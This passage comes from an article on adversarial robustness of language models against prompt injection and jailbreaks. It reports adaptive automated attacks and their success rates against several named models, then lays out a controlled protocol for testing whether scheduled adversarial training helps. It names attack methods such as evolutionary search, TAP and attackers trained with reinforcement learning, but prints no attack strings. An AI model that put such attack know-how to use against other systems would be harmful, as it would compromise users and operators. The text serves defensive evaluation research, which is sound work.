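Google DeepMind described a similar cycle in its May 2025 report on defending Gemini against prompt injection. Its researchers ran automated attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini and adapted the attacks to each defence. They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to continue with the user's task despite injections that had previously succeeded, and attacked the trained model again. After the training, attacks succeeded less often and the model's ordinary abilities did not decline significantly, but some attacks still worked.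 Defences that had looked strong against unchanged attacks were often much weaker once the researchers adapted the attacks.

Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, with no external defence. A standard injection template succeeded in 30% of their AgentDojo scenarios, and the evolutionary search succeeded in 100%, with a median of 13 queries. They had no untrained version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison, so these results don't contradict Google's finding that training helped. They do show that training can produce a real reduction in successful attacks in one laboratory's tests, while attacks still succeed in every scenario of another test.

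The difference between static and adaptive testing is clearest for GPT-5 Mini. The injection template never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Successful searches took a median of 58 queries, about four times the median for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 2026 results follow the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues report that an automated attack project called GPT-Red found prompt injections that worked against GPT models up to and including GPT-5.5. In their own tests on leading models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, X-Teaming's success rates ranged from 56.7% to 84.9%. The finished models were trained with many methods, so these rates don't measure how much protection adversarial training gave.

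### A test for a claimed gain from scheduling

A developer might claim that strengthening attacks gradually during training, or ordering prompts from easy to hard, makes a chat model more robust. A convincing test would train the competing versions under equal conditions, then let an attacker adapt its attacks to each trained model.

1. **Train the controls.** Train one version with the schedule, one at full attack strength for the same number of updates, and one at constant strength with the same total computation. If the claim concerns order, add a version with the same examples shuffled. Use the same starting model and five random seeds for each version.
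2. **Match over-refusal.** Use preliminary runs to adjust the share of harmless training data until the versions refuse similar proportions of harmless jailbreak-like prompts. Then fix that share for the main runs.
3. **Freeze the models.** Choose each checkpoint with a validation attack that won't appear in the final test. Make no further changes after the final attacks begin.
4. **Start with cheap attacks.** Run a suffix search, a rewriting attack such as TAP and an evolutionary search separately against every model. Include at least one kind of attack that was absent from training. If the claimed gain disappears here, there is no need for the more expensive tests.
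5. **Train new attackers.** For each remaining model, train three attackers with reinforcement learning from different seeds. Give them a full description of the schedule and the same budget for every model. They may train on the test requests themselves, as a real attacker would.
6. **Add people.** Ask experienced human attackers to test a smaller sample without telling them which version they are attacking. Give each version the same total time.
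7. **Report the whole search.** Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds, and plot the share broken against the number of queries. Treat unbroken requests as needing more than the budget, not as missing data. Check a random sample of the judge's verdicts by hand for every version.

Each version must face the same number of attackers. The tests should also check for gradient masking by comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't.

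The developer should set the decision rule in advance. For example, the schedule might count as an improvement only if the share of broken requests is lower than for each control and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If that share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, then with five seeds per version the interval extends about 4.4 points on either side of the measured difference. It would exclude zero for an eight-point gain but not for a three-point one. Resampling the test requests as well as the seeds would show whether the result depends on a few unusual requests.

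A claim that the schedule saves computation needs a different rule. The developer could choose the largest acceptable loss of robustness relative to full-strength training, say five points, and require the whole interval for the loss to lie below it. Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a small or noisy experiment could miss a serious loss.

Training new attackers takes the most computing power. Three versions with five seeds each make 15 models, and training three attackers against each model takes 45 runs. Yun and colleagues needed about 22.5 hours to train their attacker against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so 45 similar runs would take about 1,000 hours on the same hardware, and longer for larger targets. A laboratory with less computing power could train new attackers for only two seeds per version, but it should claim only that its schedule withstood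 the less compute-intensive attacks on all five.
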